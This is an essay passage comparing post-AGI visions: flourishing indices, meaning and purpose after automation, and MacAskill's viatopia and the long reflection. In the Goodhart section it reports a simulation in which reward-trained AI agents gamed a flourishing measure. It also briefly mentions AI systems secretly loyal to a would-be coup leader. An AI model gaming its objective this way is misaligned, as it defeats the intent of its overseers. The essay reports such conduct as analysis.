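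In the proposal's invented example, a firm introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over a year. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the firm makes money, but its workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. Although this might count as a financial success, the safeguards would require the firm to try again, perhaps by guaranteeing jobs or sharing the gains. This requirement is the most persuasive part of the proposal, and it does not depend on the total score.

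### A definition of economic value

Ruan's companion paper explains why flourishing should be the thing that economists count. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), the economic value of anything is what it adds to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish, within social and planetary limits. A free medical discovery might have enormous value on this definition and earn nobody any money. Ruan calls this Flourishing Value Theory and lists seven commitments:

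1. *Counterfactual*: value is the difference something makes compared with what would have happened without it.
2. *Multidimensional*: it covers the same six kinds of well-being, and others can join the list.
3. *Capability-based*: it includes what people are really able to do and be, as Sen and Nussbaum argued.
4. *Agency-preserving*: people must be able to choose without manipulation, refuse, leave, and change their aims.
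5. *Distribution-sensitive*: it matters who gains, who loses and how well off they were before.
6. *Dynamic and regenerative*: effects that last and build on themselves count, such as trust, learning and the recovery of ecosystems.
7. *Constrained*: gains do not automatically make up for violating rights, basic flourishing or planetary limits.

Ruan compares two firms that install identical AI and halve the human work needed for each unit of output. One lays people off quickly and passes the gains to shareholders. The other phases the change in, shares its profits and shortens the working week. The firms score about the same on productivity, so Ruan concludes that we have to evaluate the AI together with the institutions around it.

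The seventh commitment is the hardest to apply. Ruan allows trade-offs between dimensions above certain floors and restricts them below those floors. In a country of fifty million, almost any large policy will push somebody below a floor, so strictly enforcing the floors for every person would block nearly all large policies. If the floors apply only to group averages, a few people can suffer badly while the average stays above the floor. Ruan also mentions enforcing the floors with a steep penalty, which would be more workable, but a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the penalty.

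### Who sets the weights

Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has calibrated their weights or tested the framework in a field trial. The Global Flourishing Study shows that the choice of weights can change which country scores higher. India averages 7.43 and Sweden 7.04 without the two financial questions, but 6.87 and 7.10 with them. The published averages imply that Sweden moves ahead once financial security has roughly a tenth of the total weight. Neither calculation is a mistake, because VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether money is part of well-being or only a means to it.

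More data would help only up to a point. The study has begun asking participants how much they value different domains, so researchers could build weights from the answers. Such a survey could show whether Swedes care more about friendship than money, but not how much friendship should count or whether Swedes and Indians should use the same weights. Ruan accepts this and wants public institutions and the people affected to set weights and floors openly. When reasonable weights give conflicting results, Ruan, like Sen, would leave the options unranked.

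### Contentment and expectations

When a person rates whether her relationships are as satisfying as she would want, she compares them with her hopes. She can reach 10 by making better friends or by wanting less from the friends she has. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, and the wording of the question makes it more likely. Expectations can also rise, so people might keep rating their health at 7 even if medicine improved greatly.

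VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that their survey mostly measures the subjective side of flourishing. Ruan and colleagues add facts about behaviour partly for this reason. The widower who talks to an AI companion might report no loneliness, but researchers could still ask whom he could call if he fell ill.

Facts about behaviour need interpretation too. Ruan and colleagues point out that more use of support services may mean that people are in trouble or that help has become easier to get. They also list divorce rates as a sign of relational well-being, but a low rate could mean that marriages are happy or that laws prevent people from leaving unhappy ones.

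### When the measure becomes the target

Measures often stop working once people have a reason to raise the scores, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A government that promised to raise its flourishing index could do so by making people's lives better, or by teaching schoolchildren that good citizens say they have a purpose, which could raise the index even if their lives were no better.

Kandasamy's measure in *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability, so that a society should need all three to do well. In a simulated economy, AI agents trained to pursue their rewards scored highly by pushing up the well-being component while settling on heavy automation with little redistribution, which defeated the measure's purpose. The model was simple, so the result is little evidence of how often real systems would do the same. But it shows that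 multiplying the components isn't enough to prevent this outcome, and Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs its own minimum level.

Ruan expects people to game flourishing metrics if institutions treat them as targets without safeguards. Ruan recommends changing the indicators from time to time, putting independent bodies in charge of them and keeping the separate scores visible. Ruan also warns against using the theory directly as an AI system's only reward. This warning is in tension with the objective R = αΠ + βF, although that objective is also explicitly not offered as a ready-made reward function. Using flourishing scores to check on powerful AI systems looks much safer than having those systems maximise them.

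### Questions written for present lives

Two of the twelve questions ask how often people worry about monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing. In a world of abundance, nearly everyone might answer "never", and those questions would no longer help distinguish societies. The scale also ends at 10, so people in one future who were completely happy by our standards might give the same answer as people in another who were capable of far deeper happiness.

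Laukkonen and colleagues concede that what supports flourishing under scarcity may differ from what supports it under abundance. Ruan leaves the list of dimensions open to change but gives no rule for changing it. Ruan's own additions include the "collective expansion of consciousness", meaning a society's growing ability to reflect, see other points of view and act together. Some people would consider this essential to a good future, while others would question whether it belongs in an economic theory. The existing surveys can't settle that disagreement, since they tested domains that people already value.

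Ruan also admits that the theory would be incomplete if AI systems had welfare of their own. A digital mind has no sleep quality to report, and its owner could train it to answer 10 to every question.

### The verdict on the common-sense utopia

The inhabitants of the common-sense utopia would score close to the maximum on happiness and financial security, and presumably on health. Its restored natural environment would score well on planetary well-being. Forethought says much less about meaning, character and relationships. If people there scored 10 on happiness, financial security and health but 5 on meaning, character and relationships, their index would be 7.5, which is lower than Indonesia's today. Hardly anyone would conclude that Indonesia is already the better society. This is a reason to distrust a single score when comparing such different worlds, and to ask what the utopia's inhabitants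 live for.

If they had engineered their own contentment, they might report 10 on every question, and the index alone would give us no reason to object. Ruan would object if the engineering had left them unable to refuse, leave or change their aims. With digital beings, we must also decide whose lives to include. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, shows that whether an economy is efficient can depend on that decision.

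If the digital beings count morally and fare well, and everyone keeps real control over their own life, the utopia passes all of Ruan's tests. Whether a society with ten times as many such people would be even better depends on the weights given to people, which Ruan, Teubner and Bremen leave for others to choose.

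## Judging a future by whether life keeps a purpose

Some writers think a rich future could fail because its people might be healthy, free and happy but have nothing left that was worth doing. They might still report having a purpose, since a person can give herself 10 out of 10 for purpose on a survey when nobody needs anything she does. *Purpose* here means having aims that are worth the effort. *Meaning* is a broader word for whatever makes a life significant as well as pleasant.

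### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. In this scenario, they reach the post-instrumental condition, where human effort has no practical use, and they can also change human nature however they like. He asks what would then give life meaning.

Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. The first, *shallow redundancy*, is the loss of paid work. Bostrom considers this relatively superficial because a society could bring people up to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation, though doing so would take deliberate effort. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson's interview with him for The Independent, Bostrom observes that people have so far used most of their extra wealth to buy more things rather than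 to work less, and says he would start by replacing the school curriculum. Many people already live without jobs, so how well people can do so is partly an empirical question.

Under *deep redundancy*, people also lose their practical reasons for what they do outside work. Suppose a woman gives up her job and spends her time running, learning Portuguese and bringing up her son. Tiny robots could keep her fit while she slept, and an AI system could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Portuguese. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI could also build a perfect substitute for a parent. Cuthbertson quotes him as writing that anyone who then "indulged in some DIY parenting" would be slightly harming their child.

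Downloading skills would come much later than the rest. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that a machine would have to read millions or even trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what was already there. The woman will have to study until a mature superintelligence can do that.

She could also lose one reason for doing something and keep another. If she runs only to stay fit, she will probably stop when she no longer needs to, but if she loves the path along the river, she may carry on. Hammerton expects many readers to consider deep redundancy a low priority for now. Bostrom's answer is that extreme cases help us tell such reasons apart, much as a particle accelerator helps physicists find out what matter is made of. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis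 writes that he finds many activities people think they value for their own sake are valued largely for practical reasons, and lose their appeal without them.

### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Bostrom offers what he calls "five rings of defence" against futility:

1. *Pleasure*: people could feel far better than anyone does now.
2. *Richer experience*: with enhanced minds, they could get more out of natural beauty or quantum physics.
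3. *Activity for its own sake*: they could do things simply because they liked doing them.
4. *Artificial purpose*: they could take on challenges that nobody needs them to meet, such as climbing Everest.
5. *Sociocultural entanglement*: some aims depend on who pursues them, such as making a gift by hand for a friend.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, orders Bostrom's answers by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. The first, for the least strict, is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain directly to produce bliss. The utopians could stimulate a sense of meaning in the same way, so they need not feel that anything was missing. A hedonist can accept this answer, but other people will worry that the utopians would be wrong about their own lives, like the man whose friends secretly despise him.

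People on the next rung want to appreciate something outside their own heads, such as art or science. Bostrom isn't sure whether they would run out of interesting things to appreciate over a billion years, but he points out that some pleasures hardly depend on novelty. Someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

He also told Bi that people with very long lives might want to leave some mysteries unsolved for a while, like bottles of a rare champagne. This fits his view that we should look for the best trajectory rather than the best state. If he is right, a future that answered every question in its first decade could be worse than one that took ten thousand years. That is much easier to accept for pure mathematics than for medicine, where patients would die waiting for cures.

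### Fun Theory

Bostrom mostly assumes that machines can do everything and asks what people would have left. Fifteen years earlier, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had treated this as a design problem. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) summarises what he calls Fun Theory, advice for imagining a world where people would want to live. He recommends picturing an ordinary day after the novelty has worn off. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again, but he might not be having much fun two months later.

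Yudkowsky mainly wants life to be challenging. He would clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than abolish work, because making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. He also wants people to do things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand, as hunter-gatherers did when they whittled their own flutes. People's actions should have lasting consequences, because playing one great video game after another doesn't add up to a life story. Mistakes should still hurt, but in proportion. Someone who touches a hot stove might get a painful blister, but nobody should end up in a wheelchair for life because they glanced away for two seconds.

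Novelty also matters, though not in everything. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that we shouldn't get bored with very basic things, such as breathing, or very general ones, such as valuing other minds, but should look for novelty in what lies between.

Superior minds threaten most of this. Yudkowsky thinks most people dislike being overshadowed, so either their emotions would have to change or the superior minds would have to keep well away from what people are trying to do. One solution he suggests is a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, where nothing more powerful arranges individual lives.

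Turning down help to keep a purpose makes sense for crosswords and mountain climbing, where the person who turns it down is the only one who loses by it. But nobody should withhold a cure for cancer so that researchers can go on looking for one. Yudkowsky accepts that a good world would have few victims left to rescue, and he expects its people to care about friends, truth and shared projects instead. Parenting is a harder case, because it matters both that the parents do it and that it goes well.

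Some of these laws resemble what psychologists call a need for competence, but Yudkowsky supports them mainly with observations about games, stories and prehistoric life. The laws are plausible guesses about what people like us would enjoy. In a related objection to Bostrom, Davis argues that people who lived to see a perfectly malleable world would change, and would want to. If they stopped minding being overshadowed, Yudkowsky's advice about superior minds would no longer apply to them.

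### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits claimed that playing games would be the only worthwhile activity in a world without scarcity. *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) sets out his definition of a game, which golf fits well. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, a goal anyone can understand without knowing about golf. The rules forbid efficient methods, such as carrying the ball there. The golfer accepts these rules just because they make the game possible.

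To an outsider this can look mad. In a passage of Suits's dialogue on Broadview Press's *Philosophizing About Games*, a man on his way to a concert at C wanders into a race and can't see why he should avoid going through B. The racer he is talking to has no interest in being at C, but likes trying to get there from A, without passing through B, before Robinson does.

Suits thought games would be so important because they take effort and are worth playing for their own sake. He also thought that art, love and friendship depend on scarcity and would disappear with it. Archer and Wildman, in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, reply that some games are works of art and others involve engaging with art, so people who played them would still have art. The claim about friendship is even harder to believe, because two friends can enjoy a walk together when neither needs anything from the other.

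Erspamer and Ridge found a deeper problem, which is that Suits's definitions make games impossible in his own utopia. The argument has three steps:

1. A game must have rules that make people use less efficient means.
2. Suits counts a method as inefficient only if it uses more of some limited resource than it has to.
3. In his utopia, nothing is limited.

Suits later suggested that games create their own scarcity. The world has plenty of playing cards, but a card game allows only fifty-two. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this doesn't make the players inefficient. If the goal is to get a ball into a hole, a utopian machine can do it instantly without using up any resources, so the golfer's slower method wastes nothing. If the goal is to win at golf, the rules don't exclude a quicker way to win, because nobody can win at golf by breaking them.

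Erspamer and Ridge favour a repair by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who replaces inefficiency with difficulty. On his account, people accept the rules of a game because they want the challenge. This seems to save the idea, since a hole-in-one would still be hard with unlimited golf balls, provided the players had limited abilities. The utopians would have to choose to keep those limits.

John Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, claims less for games than Suits does. He argues that the end of work could be good for people by freeing them from miserable jobs and leaving them time to create and explore. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he imagines machines solving moral crises and making great discoveries while people play increasingly elaborate games. He says the games would not solve moral problems or bring anyone income or status, but could still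 be valuable. He may be wrong about status, since a champion would surely have some among people who cared about the game.

### Does artificial difficulty count?

People already choose difficulty that they could avoid. Climbers still climb mountains that they could go up by helicopter, and millions of people play chess even though computers have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way round it, even if nobody takes the easy way. But many other things also depend on climbers and chess players, and we know much less about people whose only difficulties are optional.

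Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he could lift in two years, a competition would mostly test who missed the fewest training sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best one and win. Sports authorities could ban such bodies, but they would have to decide what counted as an unfair advantage when engineers could redesign every part of an athlete.

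Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, setting aside places where utopia does not apply. A climber who fell into a crevasse in one of these places could really die. She might change her mind while lying there and shout for help. Someone would have to decide in advance whether a rescuer should come, and he asks whether it should be legal to enter without a safe word.

A challenge is real if the person might fail and success depends on what they do. A climb is no easier when the reason for it is invented, so artificial difficulty can provide skill, excitement and achievement. But it can't make the result matter to anyone who wasn't already interested in the game, and some people think meaning depends on the result mattering to people outside it.

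### Whether meaning requires making a difference

Their argument goes like this:

1. A life has meaning only if the person makes a difference by bringing about something good.
2. In a solved world nobody makes a difference, because machines can do everything better.
3. So lives in a solved world lack meaning.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds a view close to the first premise. As Hammerton describes it, one crucial ingredient of a meaningful life is an orientation towards the good that actually produces value in the world. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. A man who listens closely to Bach and is delighted when his neighbours do well has an admirable attitude to good things, though he didn't produce them. In a utopia he would have more to appreciate. Hammerton finds Bostrom's theory plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against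 its rivals. So the first premise is open to doubt, but Bostrom hasn't refuted it.

Alexander's objection is that most people don't make a unique difference now. If a nurse in a large hospital had chosen another career, the hospital would have hired someone about as good, and her patients would have done about as well. If meaning required making a unique difference, her work would have very little meaning, which is hard to believe. It is more natural to say that her work has meaning because she looks after people, even if someone else could have done it. By the same reasoning, a man in a solved world who cooks dinner for his friends also does some good, even though a machine would have cooked a better one.

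The comparison with the present holds for individuals but not for groups. Each nurse today is replaceable, but she belongs to a group that people can't do without. If every nurse stopped work tomorrow, patients would die. If every human cook in a solved world stopped cooking, people would eat slightly better, because machines would cook all the food. Someone who thinks meaning comes from playing a part in something necessary can therefore accept Alexander's point about individuals and still think that a solved world would lose something.

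The second premise says that nobody would make a difference, and a trick that Alexander takes from Bostrom's book seems to refute it. Ann pledges to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, and has her brain altered so that she can't go back on it. Ben now makes a real difference by climbing, and Ann has done him a favour by giving him a purpose. Alexander rightly finds this gimmicky, since by the same reasoning arsonists do firefighters a favour by starting fires. He finds a more natural example in a sports team whose community badly wants it to win, because the supporters did not start caring in order to give the players a purpose.

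Religious ritual is a better counterexample. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on someone's behalf. Someone with no religion might still want to carry out a dead grandmother's last request, which only her descendants can fulfill. Alexander worries that superintelligent people might work out which religion, if any, is true. The rituals would lose their point if none is, and going to church might come to feel like a routine obligation if one is.

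Politics might survive too. People would still have to agree on rules, such as when to rescue a climber who has changed her mind, and they may want to decide for themselves even if a machine would decide better. Altman and Pachocki give people a similar role. But one voter among a hundred billion would make almost no difference to the result, so having a say would not make most people important.

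### Being needed by particular people

Bostrom told Bi that relationships are one of the more plausible sources of lasting purpose. Suppose a robot that looked exactly like the runner took her place at home and did everything for her son a little better. Bostrom thinks something would still be lost, even if nobody noticed the switch, because there is value in continuing the relationship that mother and son already have. A hedonist would disagree, but on a preference view the boy would be worse off if he wanted his real mother, even if he never found out.

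A mother is needed in a stronger sense than any worker is. Bostrom notes that people may want their priests, politicians and prostitutes to be human, but another human could usually do those jobs. The boy wants his mother in particular. Even if she left his medicine and his algebra to machines, only she could be his mother at bedtime, which makes the remark about DIY parenting much less troubling.

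But the argument applies only to relationships that already exist. A child raised by machines from birth would have no human parent to lose, so the argument gives no reason to raise him any other way. It also assumes that people go on wanting each other. If the widower with an AI companion stops ringing his sister, she loses something no machine can replace, unless she has a companion of her own and no longer needs him enough to notice. Yudkowsky would resist offering people artificially perfect partners, partly because dealing with other people is one of the most complex things anyone does. Whether people stay important to each other may depend more on which products companies sell than on the limits of what machines can do.

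### How much purpose is worth

Bostrom's other main reason for optimism is that a solved world could be good even if it lacked meaning, because its pleasures and beauty might make up for the loss. Hammerton replies that this argument requires an account of how to weigh meaning against other goods, which Bostrom doesn't give.

One of Bostrom's thought experiments suggests a rough way to weigh purpose against the other things that make a life good. In the version Davis describes, a coin toss gives you either a perfect life or death, and the question is what odds you would accept. Suppose a woman would need at least a 60% chance of a perfect life that included making a difference, but at least an 80% chance if the life was just as good in every other way and she made no difference to anyone. If death counts as zero, her present life is worth 0.6 of the first life and 0.8 of the second. The life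 without purpose is then worth 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or three quarters, of the life with it, but still 25% more than her present life.

Someone else might refuse the second gamble at any odds. Fear of death would distort these answers. They would also measure how much people value purpose today, which is only indirect evidence of how much it contributes to a good life. But anyone who thinks a solved world would be worse than the present must value purpose very highly, because the present also contains dementia, famine and war.

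### The verdict on the common-sense utopia

In Forethought's common-sense utopia, science and technology keep advancing, but Forethought doesn't say whether people or machines make the discoveries. If people do, many of them have work that matters, and the utopia does well by this standard. If machines do everything better, the verdict depends on the first premise. On Metz's view, most lives there would lack an important kind of meaning, apart from whatever people could still do for family and friends. On Bostrom's view, those lives could be full of meaning. Suits would find little wrong with this future as long as people played good games.

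Yudkowsky would probably find a restored paradise at peace too calm. He quotes George Orwell's remark that utopias are chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss. The inhabitants would be free to make their lives harder. A few thousand of them could found a town without machines, where they would go hungry if the harvest failed. Their children would not have chosen that risk, so the rest of society would have to decide whether to send food.

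The utopia's digital beings might have less trouble finding a purpose. If they have experiences of their own and do the work that keeps a hundred billion people alive, they make an enormous difference, so on Metz's view they could lead more meaningful lives than the people who own them.

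## Aiming for a society that can still correct its course

Metz, Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about what would give life a purpose in a rich future, and people a thousand years from now might think all three were wrong. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill notes that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and cared a great deal about ethics, and argues that we are probably making moral mistakes just as serious. If he is right, it is too early to describe the best possible society. We could instead judge a society by how well placed it is to work out what the best future would be and then reach it.

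### What counts as a viatopia

MacAskill calls a society in this position a viatopia, which loosely means a society on track for a near-best future. His exact definition, in a note to the Forethought essay, is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, or at least 0.5 on Forethought's scale from 0 to 1. This expected value uses the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

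An "outcome" here is the whole history of a society, including how it came about. People can therefore still use the definition if they think no future could be near-best if a dictator seized power to create it, however kind the dictator turned out to be.

Today's world is probably far from being a viatopia. In MacAskill's example, removing every risk of catastrophe raised the future's expected value only from 0.08 to 0.10, so a society could be free of those risks and still not be a viatopia.

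The exact definition doesn't quite match the loose one. A society certain to reach a future worth 0.6 would be a viatopia, even though it had no chance of a near-best future, which must be worth at least 0.9. A society with a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would also qualify, though few people would describe it as on track. For people who reject such numbers, MacAskill offers another version, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version seems closer to what he has in mind, because it excludes both societies.

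### Blueprints and repairs

MacAskill contrasts his approach with two others. The first, utopianism, means working out what an ideal society would be like and aiming for it. He distrusts it because earlier utopias have aged badly. The second is to solve the most urgent problems one by one, without any overall vision. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and decades later the futurist Kevin Kelly called it protopianism. It is like climbing in fog by always stepping uphill, which gets you to the top of a hill, but perhaps not the highest one.

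The great advantage of piecemeal improvement is that people can see whether a small reform has worked and undo it if it hasn't. But nobody can learn from a disaster that ends civilisation, as Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies such risks, told the interviewer Andy Fitch. MacAskill objects that this approach gives no guidance on what to do first when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether we should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

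Simon, a reader of the Forethought essay, asked when the two approaches would recommend different things, since piecemeal reformers also want peace, science and prosperity. Space law is one case where they would. Hardly anyone suffers today because the rules on mining asteroids are vague, so someone who dealt with the most urgent problems first might never get to them. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a country or company that took control of the solar system's resources could have a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. He therefore suggests agreeing now on restrictions that would take effect later, perhaps when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

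Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, describe a similar choice about institutions. Reformers can aim at an ideal arrangement, however long it takes, or they can use experiments to make institutions "better at getting better". Charbel-Raphael would combine the approaches, with small communities trying out their own utopias, a budget for the most pressing problems, and viatopia as a shared goal.

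Some people aim for a particular destination, such as the common-sense utopia, and succeed only if society gets there. Others aim for a good process, and can succeed even if it leads to a world that nobody today would recognise. The two aims conflict most over permanent decisions. People who are sure of their destination have a reason to rule out the alternatives, but on a process view, ruling them out would count as failure. MacAskill's viatopia has elements of both, because he describes conditions for a good process but judges them by the futures they are likely to produce.

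### Societal primary goods

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what their own aims in life would be. They could still know that they would want primary goods such as freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill thinks a whole society is in a similar position if it doesn't yet know what future to aim for. He suggests five *societal primary goods*, which would be useful whatever it decided:

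- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the means to benefit from trade
- hardly any risk of catastrophe

He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and its people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and decisions should help people achieve what they value. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional.

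Another reader, David Mathers, pointed out that the essay doesn't mention concentrated wealth or power. A competent dictatorship could have all five societal primary goods, and it would favor stability. MacAskill does address this in *How to Make the Future Better*, where preventing autocracy is his first way of keeping options open. He worries that AI systems could be loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone else, or that a small group could have sole access to systems capable of planning a coup. He suggests, among other things, that armed forces buy their AI from several suppliers.

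The list is meant to be neutral between theories of well-being, but some items are more neutral than others. Hedonists and objective-list theorists could both use wealth and science. A community that thinks wealth corrupts people could turn down its share, although it would still live among rich neighbours. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might not want humanity to be safe. Helping people to achieve what they value sounds a lot like preference satisfaction, which a hedonist would support only if it made people happier.

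The steering conditions also assume that people discover what is good by reflecting and arguing. Someone who believes that God has already revealed it might see a thousand years of open debate as temptation. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage from MacAskill's book in which he says that if some set of values is going to become permanent, it should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The post criticizes him for paying too little attention to conscience. Probably no list of conditions could be neutral between people who want to keep exploring what is good and people who think they already know.

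### A very long conversation

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security?*, proposes a strategy in three phases. Humanity would first make itself lastingly safe from existential catastrophe, then hold a *long reflection* on what to do with its future, and only then act on it. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggests a million years. Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years, and 10,000 years is as small a part of that as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

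Ord told Fitch that the reflection would be a public conversation that people could join, while others got on with their own projects. Participants might discuss whether to have one civilisation or several, and whether several civilisations would need a constitution to stop them from fighting each other.

The researcher Wei Dai doubts that more time would be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) argues that people are bad at philosophy without realising it, easy to manipulate, and inclined to use morality to compete for status. In Dai's view, they would need to correct these flaws before building very powerful technologies. In the discussion under the piece, Ord agreed with much of this and said he saw the correction as part of the long reflection, but he would make humanity safe first. Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has mostly corrected itself, because overconfident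 people might end the process early.

Ord also said there that he had meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, with help from safer tools such as programs that prove theorems. MacAskill's essay is about society after superintelligence, and he now thinks the reflection might not take long, because AI could do so much of the thinking. But people would then have to trust the AI's philosophy before they had finished working out their own.

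### Communities that people can leave

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a framework, or meta-utopia, in which many communities pursue different visions of the good life. Anyone may leave a community, and no community may impose its vision on another. One reason to favour this framework is that nobody has the right to choose other people's values for them. MacAskill favours a similar idea for a different reason, that people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time.

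One of these reasons can hold where another fails. If everyone freely moved to the same pleasant, shallow place, nobody would have violated anyone's liberty, but the best society might have lost. Communities might also win by growing faster or advertising better.

The right to leave is hard to guarantee. Suppose a woman born in a settlement on one of Jupiter's moons wants to leave. She needs a ship, some idea of what life is like elsewhere, and a community that will take her. She also needs an enforcer strong enough to make the settlement release her, and she can't leave that enforcer's territory. States do this job today, with mixed results. The job would be much harder if some communities had far more capable AI than others. A settlement could even create digital members who never wanted to leave, so the enforcer might have to control what kinds of minds people could make. The framework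 therefore needs one powerful institution over everybody, and that institution has to stay open to correction too.

### Enough for everyone

People with different aims might cooperate to reach what the engineer Eric Drexler calls Paretopia. In MacAskill's summary, AI could produce so much that everyone would get vastly more of what they want by working together. For most people, making sure this happens matters much more than getting a larger share.

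MacAskill makes a similar point about countries racing to build superintelligence. He says 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for anyone who gets less benefit from each extra slice. For someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible, the two options are equally good, apart from the losses from fighting. Abundance also does little to satisfy people who want to be richer or more powerful than everyone else.

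Simon suggested relying on markets, with governments breaking up monopolies and taxing harmful side effects. He cited economic theorems about how well markets work. Ord replied that the first of these theorems shows only that markets reach an outcome where nobody could be made better off without someone else losing, which could be true of a world where one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable. A second theorem shows that markets can reach the best outcome after a transfer of wealth, but the transfer might have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was important. It would matter even more if machines did all the work, because people who owned nothing would have nothing to sell.

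### Asking an AI what people would want

Yudkowsky's proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, has a powerful AI do most of the reflection. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where these improved wishes largely agreed, and would need less agreement to veto something than to do it. If it found no agreement, it would stop. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, after which people could choose another arrangement.

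An AI that worked out what people would want if they understood more might correct mistakes that everyone shares. In Aristotle's Athens, it might have ended slavery by working out what the free citizens would want after understanding their slaves' lives, whereas an AI that gave them what they asked for might have made slavery more efficient. But the programmers would have to decide whose wishes to include, and Athenian programmers might have left out the slaves. The AI's answer would also be very hard to check, because nobody could compare it with what people would really have wanted.

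MacAskill said in an early interview that it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them offer arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least for a long time. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* raised the concern that the result of reflection, whether by humans or machines, may depend on the path it takes. Someone who studies world history before philosophy might end up with different values from someone who studies them in the reverse order. The commenter suggested not pursuing any one set of values to the extreme, and starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty.

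### Whether anyone can aim at an unknown target

Mathers also asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. MacAskill compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life but can still see that a good education will keep options open. The comparison is helpful, but we know education is useful because we have watched millions of teenagers grow up. Nobody has watched a civilisation reach a near-best future, so we can't check whether ours has a 50% or a 5% chance of reaching one.

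We know more about what stops a society from correcting itself. Extinction prevents it completely, and censorship and permanent one-party rule largely prevent it. So we can tell that some changes would make things worse, even if we don't know how close we are to a viatopia.

Whether a free society will improve is less certain. Ord is optimistic because people have made moral progress over three thousand years, often in difficult conditions and with very few people free to think about moral questions. Dai shares some of this hope but calls the progress mysterious. Another commenter thinks it is easy to explain, because machines made slavery less useful and people now earn trust by appearing kind. In this commenter's view, most people still follow the crowd, which is why they condemn cruelty to animals but keep buying products that involve it. If technology caused most of this progress, it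 is weak evidence that people will correct mistakes that remain profitable.

Another problem with hoping that better arguments will win, according to Dai, is that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Moral philosophers usually can't settle such disagreements with an experiment, as scientists often can.

### Keeping options open by force

Even if everyone agreed not to settle other star systems for a thousand years, someone would have to stop every government, company and billionaire from launching a probe during that time. An authority with that much power would be very hard to remove. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Long reflection* reports the more general criticism that almost eliminating existential risk would probably require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and human enhancement, the same decisions that people were supposed to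 reflect on first. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* adds that humanity might already have created a dystopia by the time it was safe.

The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, observes that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but it would now cost a fortune to rebuild them. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. Ord calls this a straw man, because he and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Delaying only those steps would be much less oppressive, but people's values could still drift somewhere bad through thousands of ordinary choices.

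MacAskill's most practical answer is to make big commitments temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, started renegotiating after five years and had definitive agreements four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill would like commitments on AI rights and the use of space to be temporary too. But an expiry date is valuable only if the parties can still bargain when it arrives, because a country that has become far stronger than the rest by then can dictate the new terms.

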